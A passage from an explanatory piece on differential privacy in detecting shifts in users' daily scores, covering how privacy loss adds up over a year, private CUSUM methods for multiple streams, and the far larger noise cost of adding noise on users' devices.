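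The guarantee covers each score separately, and the privacy losses add up across a person's scores. With daily scores, an ε of 1 per score could mean an ε of 365 for Marta's year, which is no real protection. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, extend the method to the sum of many streams' CUSUMs, with the same limitation. In their simulations with five streams, privacy moderately lengthened the detection delay. Their alarm doesn't identify the affected streams. They see this as a gap to fill, but it is an advantage when the aim is to avoid naming anyone.

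With enough users, a service could protect the privacy of each person's data over a whole year and still detect a common shift. Suppose it limits every standardised score to between −3 and 3, publishes a daily average and adds enough noise for a total ε of 1 over 365 days. With 10,000 users, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.31, and detecting a common shift of 0.02 takes about a year, compared with a few days without the noise. With a million users, the standard deviation falls to 0.003 and the shift is obvious almost at once, ignoring the effects of news.

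The service still holds everyone's raw scores in this scheme. Users who don't trust it could have their devices add noise to the scores before sending them, but this requires far more noise in total. In a related detection problem, *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) found that adding noise on each device lengthens the detection delay in proportion to 1/ε², or by a factor of 100 at ε = 0.1. If each device sent one noisy score a month, with the same total ε of 1 for the year, all 100 million users of the service in this example would have to take part for a shift of 0.02 to stand out as clearly in the monthly average as it did in the daily average of 10,000 unprotected users.
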